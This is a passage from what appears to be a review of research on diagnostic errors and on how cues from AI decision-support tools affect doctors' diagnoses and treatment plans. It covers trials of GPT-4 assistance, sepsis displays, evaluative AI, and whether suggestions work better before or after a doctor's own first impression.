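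Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion spent 3.9 seconds looking at the findings that pointed to the right diagnosis, about as long as residents who had received a correct suggestion. Residents who overcame a wrong suggestion spent 6.3 seconds on those findings. Most of the residents who went wrong had therefore looked at the evidence against the suggestion but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. The researchers had instead expected residents to look longest at the findings that supported their final answer.

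This is hard to reconcile with the idea that errors come mainly from ignoring evidence. It fits better with doctors misinterpreting the evidence or not knowing what it meant. Staal and colleagues cite earlier work, including *Believing is seeing* (2002), in which LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman studied how a diagnostic hypothesis affects how people interpret clinical features. The eye-tracking data cannot separate interpretation from knowledge, because looking longer may help a resident find the answer, or a resident who knows the disease may know where to look. Staal and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, since experts reading medical images also concentrate on the relevant areas. The comparison is based on only 22 diagnoses in which a resident overcame a wrong suggestion.

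The residents had little sense of when they were wrong. Their average confidence was 67% when they accepted a wrong suggestion and 64% when they correctly rejected one. A doctor who checks only when in doubt would miss many of these errors.

### Reflection, checklists and training about bias

Telling doctors exactly what to do with extra time works better than telling them to be careful, which does little. In a method called deliberate reflection, the doctor returns to the case, writes down the findings and marks any that do not fit the working diagnosis. The doctor then lists other possible diagnoses, checks the findings against each one and changes the diagnosis if another fits better.

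The psychologist Lambe and colleagues systematically reviewed experiments on ways to improve doctors' reasoning. Guided reflection was the most consistently successful, with benefits across five studies. In one experiment, however, it helped residents only with complex cases and students only with simple ones. Residents could presumably solve the simple cases without it, while students did not know enough to solve the complex ones even with it.

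Experimenters usually choose the cases that people reflect on, often because those cases are misleading, but a practising doctor has to notice which diagnosis needs another look. In an experiment in Hamilton, Canada, 47 residents diagnosed 16 cases and could then revise any of their answers. They changed only 60 of 745 diagnoses, and the number of fully correct ones rose from 309 (41%) to 322 (43%).

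*Blink or think* reports somewhat more hopeful results from 500 residents who took an American certification exam in 2010. They changed an average of 9.6 out of 80 answers, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as changes from right to wrong. The average net gain was therefore at most about three answers. Reconsidering is also easier in an exam than in a clinic, because the correct answer is printed among the options.

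Checklists could remind doctors to do some of this work. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, Ely, Graber and Croskerry trace many diagnostic errors to biases and failed heuristics, and follow the example of pilots and nuclear plant operators, who have reduced errors with checklists. One experiment compared two kinds. A debiasing checklist contained general questions, such as whether the doctor had considered the flaws of heuristic thinking. A case-specific checklist gave 25 diagnoses that might explain the patient's problem. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy.

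Training doctors to recognise their own biases has had disappointing results. Residents can learn to define biases and identify some of them in videos, but two trials with medical students on emergency placements found no reduction in errors. A workshop for family-medicine residents did not improve their diagnoses. Le and colleagues cite a first-year course after which many students reported being more aware of cognitive biases, but this does not show that they made fewer errors.

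Few such trials have been done, so a better course might still work. But Zwaan's physicians could not agree on which biases were present in a written case, even with a list in front of them. Doctors who took a course would have to recognize biases in their own thinking, during a busy shift and before knowing the outcome, which is surely harder.

### Where Croskerry and Norman disagree

Croskerry is the best-known advocate of the view that diagnostic errors come from how doctors think. His universal model includes a "rational override" to catch such errors, and in *Clinical cognition and diagnostic error*, also from 2009, he argues that features of the dual-process model explain how diagnosis fails. On this view, a doctor who knows pulmonary embolism well can still miss it by failing to check a quick impression of pneumonia.

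Norman and his colleagues have become steadily more critical of the view that hasty thinking causes diagnostic errors. In their 2024 paper on dual-process models, they argue that errors arise in both fast and slow thinking, and that the cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than faulty processing. They have a good point about slow thinking, because a doctor may work carefully through the evidence and still give the D-dimer too much weight.

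The word "access" makes the disagreement smaller. Suppose the doctor learned years ago that embolism can cause a fever but does not think of it when the woman arrives. Norman could call this a failure to retrieve knowledge, and Croskerry could call the same event a bias towards the more familiar disease. Almost no error could count against Norman's theory if every forgotten fact counts as missing knowledge, or against Croskerry's if every wrong first impression counts as a bias.

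Most of the experiments favour Norman's view that diagnostic errors come mainly from missing knowledge. If unchecked intuition were the main problem, as Croskerry argues, slowing down and training about biases should have reduced errors, but neither did. Knowing the features that separate look-alike diseases should also have mattered less than it did in Mamede's 2020 trial. Deliberate reflection gives Croskerry's view some support because it corrects errors without teaching doctors new facts, so some of them must have had the knowledge they needed and failed to use it.

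If knowledge prevents errors, as Norman argues, doctors should become more accurate the longer they practise, but Mamede and colleagues note that studies have found accuracy tends to decline slightly. One possible answer is that years in practice are a poor measure of what a doctor knows about a particular pair of diseases. The residents in the 2020 trial differed in knowledge despite having similar experience.

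Other researchers have taken a middle position. Sánchez concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to diagnostic failure to a similar degree. The evidence cannot support even that rough division, because nobody can reliably sort real errors into the two groups. It is more useful for judging remedies than causes. Remedies that apply specific medical knowledge to the case have generally worked better than those in which doctors monitor their own thinking.

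### Two kinds of help for the same doctor

Once the doctor has entered "chest infection" for the woman, one kind of help is a prompt to stop and think, such as "What else could this be?" Another kind supplies knowledge, such as the fact that a sore calf after a long journey would fit a pulmonary embolism, which can also cause a fever.

If Croskerry is right, the general question should often be enough, because the doctor already knows about embolism and only has to pause. If Norman is right, it will help only doctors who can think of embolism, and the rest will need the specific suggestion. An experimenter could test this by measuring what doctors know about embolism, then randomly giving them one of the two prompts. Sánchez expects AI to help most when it gives doctors relevant knowledge and helps them tell competing diagnoses apart without adding to their mental load, but found no study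 that tested this directly.

A specific suggestion can also mislead the doctor if it is wrong. This happened to many of Staal's residents, who saw a colleague's wrong diagnosis on the same screen as the evidence against it. The general question "What else could this be?" avoids this risk because it names no disease, though it may waste time or lead to unnecessary tests when the first diagnosis was right.

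## What an AI-generated cue is, and how cues changed treatment plans

An AI program can supply a cue as a question, such as "What else could this be?", or as a possible diagnosis, such as "pulmonary embolism". Most research counts how often doctors follow a program's advice. That count would misrepresent a doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" and thinks it unlikely, but still asks the patient about her calf and changes the diagnosis because of her answer.

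### Cues, recommendations, explanations and alarms

A recommendation proposes one diagnosis or course of action, such as "order a CT angiogram". An explanation gives the program's reasons, such as the woman's low oxygen level and her recent journey. An alarm interrupts the doctor when a measure, usually a risk score, passes a set level. Each of these contains at least one cue, because it names a plan, points to a finding or reports a risk. A cue can also appear alone, with nothing for the doctor to accept or refuse.

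Even an ordinary summary of a patient's record contains cues, since it affects which findings the doctor sees first. Yi and colleagues found that physicians now use AI mainly to write and summarise notes, and that these notes and summaries often leave out how a patient's condition has changed over time.

A correct alert can come too late to change treatment. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, interviewed five physicians and a nurse about the Epic Sepsis Module, a widely used program that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when it is high. All six ignored it. An emergency physician estimated that staff who relied on the program would usually recognise sepsis three to four hours late. Hospital policy still required someone to answer each alert, even if only to record that treatment had begun.

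One of the six clinicians doubted that a risk score of 10% or 90% would change a decision, but would gladly consider sepsis if the program "simply tells me to think about it". A clinician who has no use for the program's late verdict could therefore still welcome the same information early, as a hypothesis. The researchers found these clinicians through colleagues and acquaintances, so the interviews cannot show how common such views are.

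### Eight types of cue

Sivaraman and colleagues designed their cues for doctors treating sepsis in intensive care. Sepsis can lower blood pressure so far that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids given into a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, so some patients later need diuretics, drugs that make the body pass the excess as urine. Guidelines leave much of the timing and amounts of these treatments to the doctor.

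Every cue came from one model, which the researchers trained on half of a set of 30,398 patients' intensive-care records. For a new patient, the model finds the 100 most similar patients, and the display reports something about them. Applied to the woman with chest pain, the eight types might look like this (the examples are invented):

| Type of cue | Example |
|---|---|
| Typical features | Her cough and mild fever are common among similar patients |
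| Unusual features | Her sore calf is rare among similar patients |
| Risk score | 20 of 100 similar patients needed intensive care |
| Risk by plan | Similar patients who had a scan at the first visit were less likely to return seriously ill |
| Peer action | Doctors scanned 35 of 100 similar patients |
| Peer consensus | Doctors did not agree on one plan for similar patients |
| Plan mention | "CT angiogram" appears in a menu of options |
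| Recommended plan | "Best option: CT angiogram" |

The researchers combined these cues into seven displays. The simplest recommended a treatment. The most interactive let the doctor choose a plan, then showed how often other doctors had chosen it and what had happened to those patients.

Risk by plan is easy to misread. Suppose patients who received diuretics died less often. Doctors may have given diuretics mainly to patients who were already recovering, because removing fluid can be dangerous while blood pressure is low. The death rate would then be lower even if diuretics did no good. Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether recommendations based on such records can ever produce better outcomes than doctors' own decisions.

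### Six teams and 25 physicians

Before testing any cues, the researchers joined six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals and interviewed some of the clinicians afterwards. The teams treated the start of sepsis largely by protocol, giving antibiotics and fluids as soon as they suspected it. They saw little use for AI advice at that point. Later decisions varied much more from doctor to doctor, and one clinician called a specialised unit an "evidence-free zone". Doctors differed especially on how much fluid to give and when to withdraw treatments.

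The think-aloud study of 25 physicians therefore used difficult cases. The participants were fellows, who had finished their general training and were learning a specialty. In a video call of 30 to 45 minutes, each fellow planned the next four hours of treatment for four patients. They saw a different AI display for each of three patients and no display for the other. The researchers partly randomised which display went with which patient, so that five or six fellows saw each combination in the study.

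At least two researchers coded each transcript for every hypothesis, doubt and plan, and noted which cue the fellow had just looked at. The fellows usually formed a first assessment on their own. They then moved back and forth between considering plans, updating the assessment, accepting or rejecting plans, and comparing the plans that remained. The researchers identified eleven ways in which a cue influenced this process:

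| Stage | Pattern of influence | Cue that prompted it | What the doctor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering plans | Considering alternatives | Plan mention | Thought about a treatment because it was on the screen |
| Considering plans | Inspiration | A surprising prediction or plan | Looked for an explanation and formed a new idea |
| Considering plans | Second-guessing | Few peers chose the plan, or its risk differed from that of other plans | Doubted a plan already in mind |
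| Updating the assessment | Resolving contradictions | Unusual feature | Looked for more findings to settle a conflict |
| Updating the assessment | Uncertainty calibration | Moderate risk score | Made gathering information a priority |
| Accepting or rejecting plans | Confirmation | A high or low risk score, risk by plan, peer choice or recommendation that agreed with the doctor | Became more confident |
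| Accepting or rejecting plans | Acceptance | Recommended plan or peer consensus | Adopted the plan before settling on another |
| Accepting or rejecting plans | Justified rejection | Recommended plan or peer consensus | Worked out why the plan was wrong for this patient |
| Accepting or rejecting plans | Adaptation | Recommended plan | Kept the plan but changed its timing or conditions |
| Comparing plans | Plan preference | Lower risk with one plan, or a peer consensus | Chose that plan |
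| Comparing plans | Acknowledging equipoise | No difference in risk, or no consensus | Chose one plan while accepting that others were reasonable |

Acceptance is the only one of these patterns in which the doctor simply agrees with the program. One fellow was surprised that similar patients had done best when doctors stopped both fluids and vasopressors. The fellow guessed that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure, and decided to give some fluid but stop treatment if the patient improved. An experiment that recorded only whether doctors followed the advice would have counted this decision as a refusal.

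### The influence of a single mention

One case involved a man in his seventies, whom the researchers called Richard. He was on his third day in intensive care, taking several vasopressors, and needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every AI display for his case mentioned diuretics in some way. Of the 19 fellows who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those gave them. Of the six fellows who had no AI, one considered diuretics.

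Merely naming a treatment seems to have led doctors to consider it, much as an early suggestion of embolism could lead them to consider that diagnosis for the woman. But the groups were small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a 7% probability of a difference at least this large if the displays had no effect. The study also compared an AI display with no display, so it cannot separate the effect of naming the treatment from the effect of everything else on the screen. A printed list of treatments might have worked just as well.

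The fellows disagreed about whether the AI had influenced them, even though many arrived at diuretics in the same way. A hospital that asked its doctors whether a display affected them could therefore underestimate the display's influence.

Unusual features also had an effect, and in one case investigating a reason for caution made the fellows more willing to give fluids. A woman called Deborah had a history of heart-valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no sign of it. Four of the five fellows whose display highlighted the old disease looked for more evidence, decided that the problem had resolved and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six fellows without AI gave her more than a litre.

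Typical features had no observed influence, which is plausible because a finding that fits the doctor's expectations needs no explanation. But typical features appeared in only one of the seven displays, next to the unusual ones, and the fellows used that display for only about eleven decisions, so a weak effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

Peer consensus had a more worrying effect in the case of Esther, a woman in her eighties who might have needed a ventilator if she received more fluid. Many fellows were choosing between fluids and vasopressors. Those who saw that most doctors had avoided vasopressors in similar patients all gave fluids. The clinician who treated the real patient gave diuretics, which remove fluid. The fellows may still have been right, but they had treated a consensus against vasopressors as a reason to give fluids, which were also risky for her.

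Fellows rarely accepted a plan that contradicted their own assessment, and did so only after finding a new reason for it. All six fellows who saw the recommendation to withdraw Richard's second vasopressor accepted it, but most of those who saw a different display, or none, assessed him in much the same way. High agreement with a program may therefore mean only that it recommends what doctors would have done without it.

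The fellows also knew they were in a study of AI, and the researchers had told them the information was generally accurate. Both may have led them to attend to the cues more closely than they would on a busy ward. Sivaraman and colleagues studied only sepsis and did not measure whether the cues improved decisions. They suggest removing cues from a display one at a time to see which ones help.

### Why a plan is harder to judge than a diagnosis

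It is hard to say whether the nine fellows who gave Richard diuretics were right. The treating clinician had made another defensible choice, giving no fluids and continuing several vasopressors. No scan can show which plan was best for Richard in the way that one can show whether the woman with chest pain has a clot.

Researchers call this part of a doctor's thinking "management reasoning". Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022), in *Management reasoning scripts*, define it as how clinicians combine medical information with the patient's preferences and circumstances to decide on treatment, further tests, follow-up and the use of limited resources. They stress that such problems often have no single best solution. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* gives the example of a woman with poorly controlled diabetes who, on the medical evidence, should inject insulin several times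 a day. Her diagnosis is not in doubt, but she cannot follow the standard treatment because she lives alone and her arthritis is too severe for her to use a syringe.

The same applies after the emergency doctor finds the clot and correctly diagnoses pulmonary embolism. The woman might be able to go home with tablets if someone can watch over her and she can return quickly. If she lives alone, far from a hospital, it might be better to admit her.

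*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* points out that treatment needs monitoring and frequent adjustment, and that patients take a more active part in choosing it than they do in diagnosis. Treatment can also provide new evidence. When a risk score suggested that one of the sepsis patients was as likely as not to need vasopressors, a fellow proposed giving her a small amount of fluid to see how she responded.

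Management scripts are the counterpart of illness scripts for choosing a plan. Cook and colleagues think they also cover tasks that involve the patient, which might include explaining the condition, describing the choices, asking what matters to the patient and arranging a follow-up. The idea resembles recognition-primed decision-making, in which a familiar situation brings a plan to mind, but places more emphasis on the conversation with the patient.

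The evidence for management scripts is thin. Four researchers studied ten short videos of staged consultations, in which some doctors followed a written script and others had been coached to perform well or badly. They had also hoped to distinguish intuitive from analytical thinking, but could not do so from the doctors' behaviour, because a slow series of questions could be habit and a quick conversation could involve several deliberate choices.

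Cook and colleagues' observations suggest how treatment plans go wrong. In some videos the doctor settled on a treatment too early, for example by automatically choosing a standard blood-pressure drug without asking about the patient's preferences. They call this premature closure on a treatment option. In one of the least effective consultations, which was also among the most fluent, the doctor explained the treatment, listed its side effects and arranged a follow-up without letting the patient speak.

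Mentioning another treatment might help a doctor who has settled too early, as it seems to have done in Richard's case. But none of the eight cue types describes what the patient wants. A program that uses the records of similar patients can show what their doctors did, but often not whether a patient refused the usual treatment or could not manage it at home.

### A trial of GPT-4 on treatment decisions

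Researchers need a way to score plans when several are defensible. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The researchers wrote five vignettes, based on real patients, about problems with no clear right answer. For each vignette, five experts agreed through several rounds of revision on which answers deserved points. One question concerned a 2-centimetre nodule found by chance in a patient's lung. A doctor might choose an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return, or repeated scans for one with a short life expectancy.

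The trial included 92 physicians, about three quarters fully trained and the rest residents. All could use their normal sources, such as medical reference sites and Google. Half could also use GPT-4, then a leading language model, through ChatGPT. Everyone had an hour to answer as many of the five cases as they could. New information arrived in stages, and they could not change earlier answers. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4.

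The table gives average scores out of 100. The researchers adjusted the differences for variation between physicians and between cases, so subtracting one average from another does not give exactly the difference shown.

| Questions | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.0 | 35.7 | 6.5 |
| Management decisions | 40.5 | 33.4 | 6.1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 56.8 | 45.8 | 12.1 |
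| Factual recall | 62.9 | 53.8 | 9.6 (not significant) |
| General management knowledge | 29.4 | 26.5 | 3.3 (not significant) |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference ran from 2.7 to 10.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The scoring lists included every answer the experts considered reasonable, and few physicians would mention them all, so a score near 40 does not mean poor care.

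That method may favour anyone with a chatbot, however. Graders gave points for good answers and took none away for bad ones, and language models tend to produce long lists of suggestions. Adjusting for the length of the answers reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. This adjustment may be too severe, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it considers more of the patient's circumstances. GPT-4 seems to have helped, but probably by less than the main result suggests.

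Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. The extra time explains little of the benefit, because each additional minute was associated with only 0.6 more points, and a 5.4-point advantage remained after adjustment for time. The researchers still recommend a comparison with physicians who simply pause to reconsider, which could test whether GPT-4 supplies useful ideas or mainly interrupts a hasty decision.

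The GPT-4 group scored higher, but its answers were not clearly safer. Graders judged 4.2% of its answers highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% in the other group, and 8.5% moderately likely, compared with 11.4%. They rated the potential harm as severe in 7.7% of the GPT-4 group's answers and 7.5% of the other group's.

GPT-4 working alone scored 43.7, almost the same as the physicians who used it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points in GPT-4's, so it is unclear from this trial whether the physicians improved GPT-4's answers or made them worse. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers had written its instructions carefully while the physicians received only basic training.

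An earlier trial by many of the same researchers had a different result. Sánchez reports that 50 physicians working on diagnostic vignettes had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, warns against concluding from this contrast that such programs generally help more with plans than with diagnoses, since the tasks, the scoring and the way physicians used the program may all have differed. The management trial also counts against that conclusion, because its largest gain was on the diagnostic questions.

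Neither trial can show which cues mattered. A physician might have asked GPT-4 for a complete plan, a list of risks or a critique of a plan already written, and the total score combines the effects of all three.

### Evidence for and against the doctor's own ideas

Some researchers want the program to criticise the doctor's ideas without offering its own answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calls this evaluative AI and compares two imaginary advisers. Bluster always says what the right answer is and defends it. Prudence asks which options you are considering and gives evidence for and against each. At a talk Miller gave, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. The vote measured only preference, and the descriptions of the advisers favoured Prudence.

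Miller illustrates the idea with a program for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without ranking them. The doctor selects one, such as basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), and sees the findings for and against it. An ordinary explanation would mostly give reasons for the program's own choice. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working version for images of skin cancer.

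The approach suits a doctor who guesses a diagnosis first and then tests it. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one idea did badly, but those who simply kept an open mind did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

It could also help doctors like the residents in Staal's eye-tracking study, who looked at the evidence against a wrong diagnosis without drawing the right conclusion. A display that marked the woman's sore calf as evidence against pneumonia would give doctors the interpretation as well as the finding.

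Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, show how a program can calculate such evidence. They use a quantity called the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative one counts against it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a sore calf is three times as common in breathless patients with a clot as in those without one, and a cough is half as common. With natural logarithms, the sore calf has a weight of +1.1 and the cough has a weight of −0.7. The total of +0.4 multiplies the odds of a clot by 1.5, which would raise a 15% chance to 21%. Adding weights is easier than multiplying ratios, but it still works only for independent findings.

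Le, Miller and colleagues tested the method on members of the public, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the program's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden. A third saw evidence about all three price bands and no prediction. The third group made the most accurate decisions. They agreed with the program's wrong predictions less often than the first group did, but were slightly more likely to disagree with its correct ones.

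Doctors know far more about disease than most people know about house prices, so they may gain less from having the evidence set out, or they may use it better. They also have less time. Miller admits that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation because it is easier. Miller intends the method for important decisions that don't come up too often and leave time to explore the options. The woman's diagnosis is important, but an emergency doctor may not have much time for it.

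After their interviews about the sepsis alarm, Zhang and colleagues built a program called SepsisLab to support the earlier steps of the decision. It predicts the risk of sepsis four hours ahead, shows how uncertain the prediction is, and lists up to five missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most. Before ordering a test, the doctor can select it and see how its result might change the prediction.

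On past records, the model scored 0.79 without laboratory results, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk. With 9.6% of the results, chosen by the program, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.90 with all of them. The program therefore seems good at choosing tests that improve its own predictions. The six clinicians who had criticised the alarm liked SepsisLab in sessions of about half an hour, though one worried about too much information. The researchers did not test whether SepsisLab led to better diagnoses.

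SepsisLab ranks tests by how much they would reduce the program's uncertainty. A test that reduces it may still be useless to the doctor if no result could move the patient's risk across the treatment threshold.

SepsisLab at least raises the possibility of sepsis with a doctor who has not thought of it. A program that only evaluates the doctor's own ideas might never mention a clot to a doctor comparing pneumonia with bronchitis. Miller's design partly avoids this by highlighting a short list of likely diagnoses, but that list is itself a cue, and a doctor who reads it before meeting the woman may start from the program's suggestions.

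## Whether a cue should come before or after the doctor's own impression

As soon as the nurse enters the woman's complaint, a program could show the emergency doctor a list of diagnoses that includes pulmonary embolism. This is early support, because the suggestions arrive before the doctor starts testing hypotheses. In late support, the program shows the list only after the doctor has typed "chest infection". The list might be the same either way, but researchers disagree about which timing leads to better diagnoses.

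### The argument for each order

Advocates of early support cite the finding that a doctor's first few hypotheses guide the rest of the visit, so a doctor who doesn't consider a disease at the start tends not to consider it later. A list of possible diagnoses that appears after the doctor has made one comes too late to prompt questions about a missed disease, and by then the doctor would have to give up a settled explanation.

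In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) add two practical reasons for giving the cue first. First, doctors often do not know when they need advice. In a trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses for a set of symptoms, junior doctors treating children looked at its advice only about 2% of the time. Second, a doctor who already favours pneumonia may fail to check for signs of anything else, and the program can only use the findings the doctor enters.

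Advocates of late support worry that the doctor will anchor on the machine's answer. Doctors can anchor on someone else's diagnosis without AI, as *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* found with a simulated patient. Of 21 physicians who started without a diagnosis, 20 reached the right one. Of 23 who started with a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism, only 15 reached the right one, and six kept the wrong diagnosis.

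A doctor who judges first also keeps an independent opinion, which is useful because people who have not influenced each other tend to make different mistakes. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024) grouped diagnoses that general practitioners (GPs) had made separately into virtual groups of three to nine GPs and took each group's most common answer. The groups were right considerably more often than the average GP. They did best when every member had seen an early list of suggestions, so a shared list does not necessarily remove the benefit of separate judgements.

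Both arguments depend on the strong influence of first ideas. They differ on whether the doctor's first idea or the program's is the greater danger, which may depend on what the program shows. A doctor can anchor on "pneumonia, 70%" much more easily than on a list of 17 diseases in random order.

### General practitioners with an early or a late list

Kostopoulou's group tested the timing of cues with 297 GPs in England, who each diagnosed nine simulated patients online. The patients had chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms, and one case, like the woman's, was a pulmonary embolism that resembled a chest infection. Each GP read a short introduction, then asked a researcher questions by phone. The researcher chose the matching answers from a prepared list and displayed them on the GP's screen.

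The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to three groups. One group worked without help. The early-support group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The late-support group first entered a diagnosis and a plan, then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet excluded. They could then ask more questions or change their answers.

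The lists came from DXplain, a diagnostic program from the 1980s. The researchers gave it only the patient's background and main complaint, and two GPs checked the results. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses and always contained the right one. Fixed rules then shortened them for the late group. For example, if a GP had found no tenderness in the chest wall, the rules removed costochondritis, an inflammation of the rib cartilage. The experiment therefore tested timing under favourable conditions. It gives little idea of how accurate doctors would be with a current AI program, which might leave out the right diagnosis or rank a wrong one first.

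GPs diagnosed 63% of cases correctly without help, 69% with early support and 65% with late support. Early support raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The improvement with late support could easily have been chance. But the researchers compared each kind of support with no support, and judging by their figures, the difference between early and late support could also have been chance.

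Early support would lead to one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients of this kind. Unaided GPs would misdiagnose about six of the 17, and early support would correct one of those six. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from one in 9 to one in 146. Kostopoulou and colleagues describe the 17 as patients who would otherwise have been misdiagnosed, but the figure includes patients whom GPs diagnose correctly without help.

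The researchers did not detect any change in how many questions the GPs asked or how long they took. This is good for a busy clinic, but it does not fit easily with the theory that early hypotheses work by guiding the search for information. The GPs may have asked different questions without asking more of them, or they may have asked the same questions and interpreted the answers differently.

The choice of cases favoured the list. The right answer was always the less common disease, so anything that drew attention away from the common one was likely to help. If the woman had actually had pneumonia, a list of 17 alternatives might have led some doctors away from the right diagnosis.

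Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the experiment with 150 doctors in Greece, using translations of the same cases. Early support raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.67, or 1.40 when the results from both countries were combined. In both countries, doctors in the late groups rarely changed their first diagnosis, as advocates of early support would expect.

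Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues ran a more realistic study, *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), in which 34 London GPs saw actors playing patients in a room set up as a surgery. Each GP saw six patients using an ordinary electronic record, then six others on a later day using a program that listed diagnoses as soon as the GP entered the complaint. Correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and appropriate plans from 59.3% to 66.2%. The consultations were not significantly longer, and the GPs did not order significantly more tests.

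This result makes it more credible that early support helps outside written cases, but it is weaker evidence about timing because no group received the list late. The program also reordered its suggestions as the GP entered symptoms, so it kept supplying cues throughout the visit. GPs recorded about 12 findings per patient with the program and fewer than two without it. Recording findings during the visit, instead of afterwards from memory, may itself have helped. GPs always used the program in the second session, so practice could also have contributed, although they did not become noticeably more accurate from one patient to the next within either session.

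### A Canadian experiment with the opposite result

In *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*, Sibbald, Monteiro, Norman and colleagues (2021) found an advantage for late support. They recruited 67 medical students, 62 residents and 61 practising physicians. Each participant worked through eight easy and eight hard written cases and listed every diagnosis that seemed relevant.

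Everyone first listed possible diagnoses from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then used Isabel, revised the list, read the rest of the case and revised the list again. The late group read the rest of the case and revised the list, then used Isabel and revised it again. The table shows how often the right diagnosis was anywhere on the list.

| What participants had seen | Early group | Late group |
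|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and complaint | 12% | 11% |
| The same, plus Isabel | 19% | – |
| Whole case, without Isabel | – | 21% |
| Whole case and Isabel | 25% | 30% |

Early use added an average of 2.3 diagnoses to each list, compared with 0.9 for late use. But the late group was five percentage points more likely to finish with the right diagnosis.

The late group's answers just before using Isabel show roughly how the early group might have done without it. By that comparison, early use added about four percentage points, and nearly all of the benefit went to students. After students had read the whole case, 24% of the lists from those who had used Isabel early contained the right diagnosis, compared with 13% from those who had not yet used it. For practising physicians, the figure was 25% in both groups, and rose to 30% in the late group after they used Isabel.

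An early list may therefore mainly help people who cannot yet think of enough possibilities themselves. Among the English GPs, the benefit of early support did not vary detectably with experience, which is evidence against this. But even the trainees were qualified doctors, so the study could not have shown a difference between students and physicians.

ISRCTN's *Enhancing Clinicians' diagnostic Hypotheses with Electronic Differential Diagnosis support*, the registration record for the Canadian study, predicted that early use would improve accuracy most. The published paper instead predicts that late use would improve accuracy and early use would mainly add hypotheses. This discrepancy doesn't change the data, but readers should not treat the result as confirming a prediction made in advance.

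### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments gave doctors different jobs and counted different things as success:

| | Kostopoulou and colleagues | Sibbald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How doctors obtained the findings | Asked for them | Read them all |
| Basis of the late suggestions | The early list, minus excluded diseases | Symptoms from the whole case |
| What doctors had committed to | One diagnosis and a plan | A list of diagnoses |
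| What counted as correct | The right single diagnosis | The right diagnosis anywhere on the list |

Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the difference between revising a list and replacing a diagnosis may explain the conflict. A doctor who has written "pneumonia, bronchitis" can add embolism without admitting a mistake, while a GP who has diagnosed pneumonia and chosen antibiotics has to abandon both to switch to embolism. But adding a diagnosis is less useful to the patient than replacing one, because it helps only if the doctor then takes it seriously enough to order a scan.

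The late suggestions in the Canadian experiment were probably better, too, because participants could enter much more information into Isabel once they had symptoms from the whole case. The English GPs' late list contained nothing that wasn't on the early list. The Canadian participants also spent longer with Isabel when they used it late, at 189 seconds per case compared with 89 seconds when they used it early. No comparison group reviewed the whole case a second time without Isabel, so some of the late benefit may have come from reconsidering the case.

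The most important difference between the two experiments is probably how doctors obtained the findings. In the Canadian experiment, every doctor eventually read the finding equivalent to the sore calf, whatever hypotheses they had formed, so an early suggestion could not help by prompting a question. In the English experiment, a GP who did not think of embolism might never learn about the calf. A cue before the doctor's own impression therefore seems more promising when the doctor still has questions to ask, and a cue afterwards when the evidence is complete. Nobody has tested this directly by changing only whether doctors must ask for the findings.

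### A language model as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors a language model's analysis before and after they formed their own impression. Seventy American physicians, 39 of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They listed three diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. The program, a version of GPT-4 with special instructions, gave its own analysis and could then summarize where that analysis and the doctor's agreed and differed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

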